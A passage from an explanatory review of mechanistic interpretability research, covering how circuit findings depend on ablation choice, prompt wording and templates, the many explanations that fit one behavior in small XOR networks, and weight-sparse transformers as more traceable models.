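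Miller and colleagues show that which circuit is correct can depend on the test. They used a tiny transformer, compiled from a known program, that reports what share of the characters so far are x's. One of its connections carries only the position of each token. Replacing that signal with its value from another text of the same length changes nothing, because the positions are the same, so the connection seems unnecessary. But replacing it with zero removes the position information, so the connection seems essential. When the researchers defined the correct circuit according to the type of replacement, all three automatic search methods they tried found it perfectly.

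The problem is less serious than it first appears, because the two tests measure different things and a researcher can choose between them. But a faithfulness score means little unless the researcher also reports what replaced the removed parts.

### Several circuits for one behavior

Even with a fixed test, more than one circuit may pass. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons to compute XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. The network was small enough for them to try every possible circuit, and 85 gave the right answers by themselves, with an average of about 536 consistent interpretations each.

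XOR can be written as "A or B, but not both" or as "A without B, or B without A". The two formulas always give the same answer but use different intermediate steps, and the activations of a few neurons may fit either. The median number of explanations that fit rose from 38 in networks with two neurons per hidden layer to 910,000 in networks with five.

The setup probably exaggerates the problem for language models. XOR has only four input combinations, so many explanations can fit it. A circuit also counted as perfect if it worked on its own, even if the full network relied on other parts. Arora and colleagues' completeness test, which removes the circuit and checks what the rest of the network can still do, might eliminate many of the 85 circuits. Training a network on up to four tasks at once reduced the number of explanations. Méloux and colleagues accept that large models may differ,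 but argue that someone would have to show why.

They also consider the practical reply that an explanation needn't be unique if it lets people predict and control the model. This is reasonable for inputs like those already tested. But two explanations that agree on every tested prompt may disagree on a new one, and people often want an explanation so they can predict how the model will behave on new prompts.

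### When the wording changes

Recent tests suggest that circuits depend heavily on the prompts used to find them. Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, searched for circuits in GPT-2 small and two one-billion-parameter versions of Llama 3.2. They drew new samples of prompts, reworded them and varied the settings, and the circuits changed under almost every variation. This is partly because common search methods save computing time by only estimating each connection's effect. But even when the researchers calculated the exact effects for the name task in GPT-2 small, a connection's importance still varied greatly from prompt to prompt.

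Wu and colleagues found that this variation depends on the prompt's template. They found a separate circuit in GPT-2 small for each of 1,000 subject-verb agreement prompts, which used several sentence templates. They measured the overlap between two circuits by dividing the number of connections they shared by the number that appeared in at least one of them. The templates fell into two groups. Circuits within a group overlapped substantially, while circuits from different groups shared almost no connections. Random noise can't easily explain such a clear division. They saw a similar dependence on templates in two other tasks and in a second model.

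Some researchers conclude that a complete circuit for a task may be impossible to find, because people can phrase a task in endless ways. This conclusion may be too strong, because two circuits can use different heads to carry out the same algorithm, for example when the subject is at a different distance from the verb. But anyone who wants to control the model by changing particular heads still needs to know which heads it will use.

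Better search methods can find more stable circuits, but they would not make a model use one circuit for every phrasing. Wu and colleagues' method gave circuits that were at least as stable as the standard method's, and often more stable, when they drew new prompts from the same template. *Certified Circuits*, a 2026 paper, seeks guarantees that a circuit will stay stable when the examples change slightly.

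Circuits predict behavior on new prompts that resemble the ones used to find them. For example, Arora and colleagues' agreement neurons predicted behavior on new sentences with the same four patterns. A harder test would be to find the neurons using three of the patterns and check whether they also predict behavior on the fourth.

Ameisen and colleagues wrote 12 prompts that Haiku completes with "during" and found no feature that was active for all of them. The model may use a common mechanism that the transcoder has split into several features, or it may use several mechanisms. Attribution graphs alone can't distinguish these cases.

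### Predicted failures and sparse models

The best answer to these doubts is a correct prediction that could have been wrong. Researchers used the name circuit and the line-break circuit to find inputs that made the models fail. An incorrect explanation could have passed the original tests, but it would have been less likely to help researchers find a new kind of error. These successes support only those particular circuits, though, and researchers rarely report how many such predictions failed.

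Another reply is to train models whose circuits are easier to check. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (OpenAI, November 2025) describes small models trained with nearly all their weights fixed at zero. Each neuron has only a few connections, so researchers can follow a computation through the actual weights without a replacement model. On simple tasks with Python code, the circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models with similar loss. In one circuit, a few components detected whether a piece of text opened with a single or double quotation mark and copied the matching one to the end. The researchers checked that these components were enough for the task and that removing them made the model fail at it.

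Researchers also used one of these circuits to predict a failure. The model worked out how deeply a list was nested by averaging a signal from opening brackets over the text. The researchers reasoned that a long list would dilute the average, and the model did make mistakes on long lists.

Sparse models need far more computing power than ordinary ones to reach the same ability, so OpenAI's results come from models well below the frontier. A model that is easy to trace may still use different circuits for different wordings. Wu and colleagues tested whether sparse training would push a model toward a single circuit for all templates, and found no strong evidence that it did.
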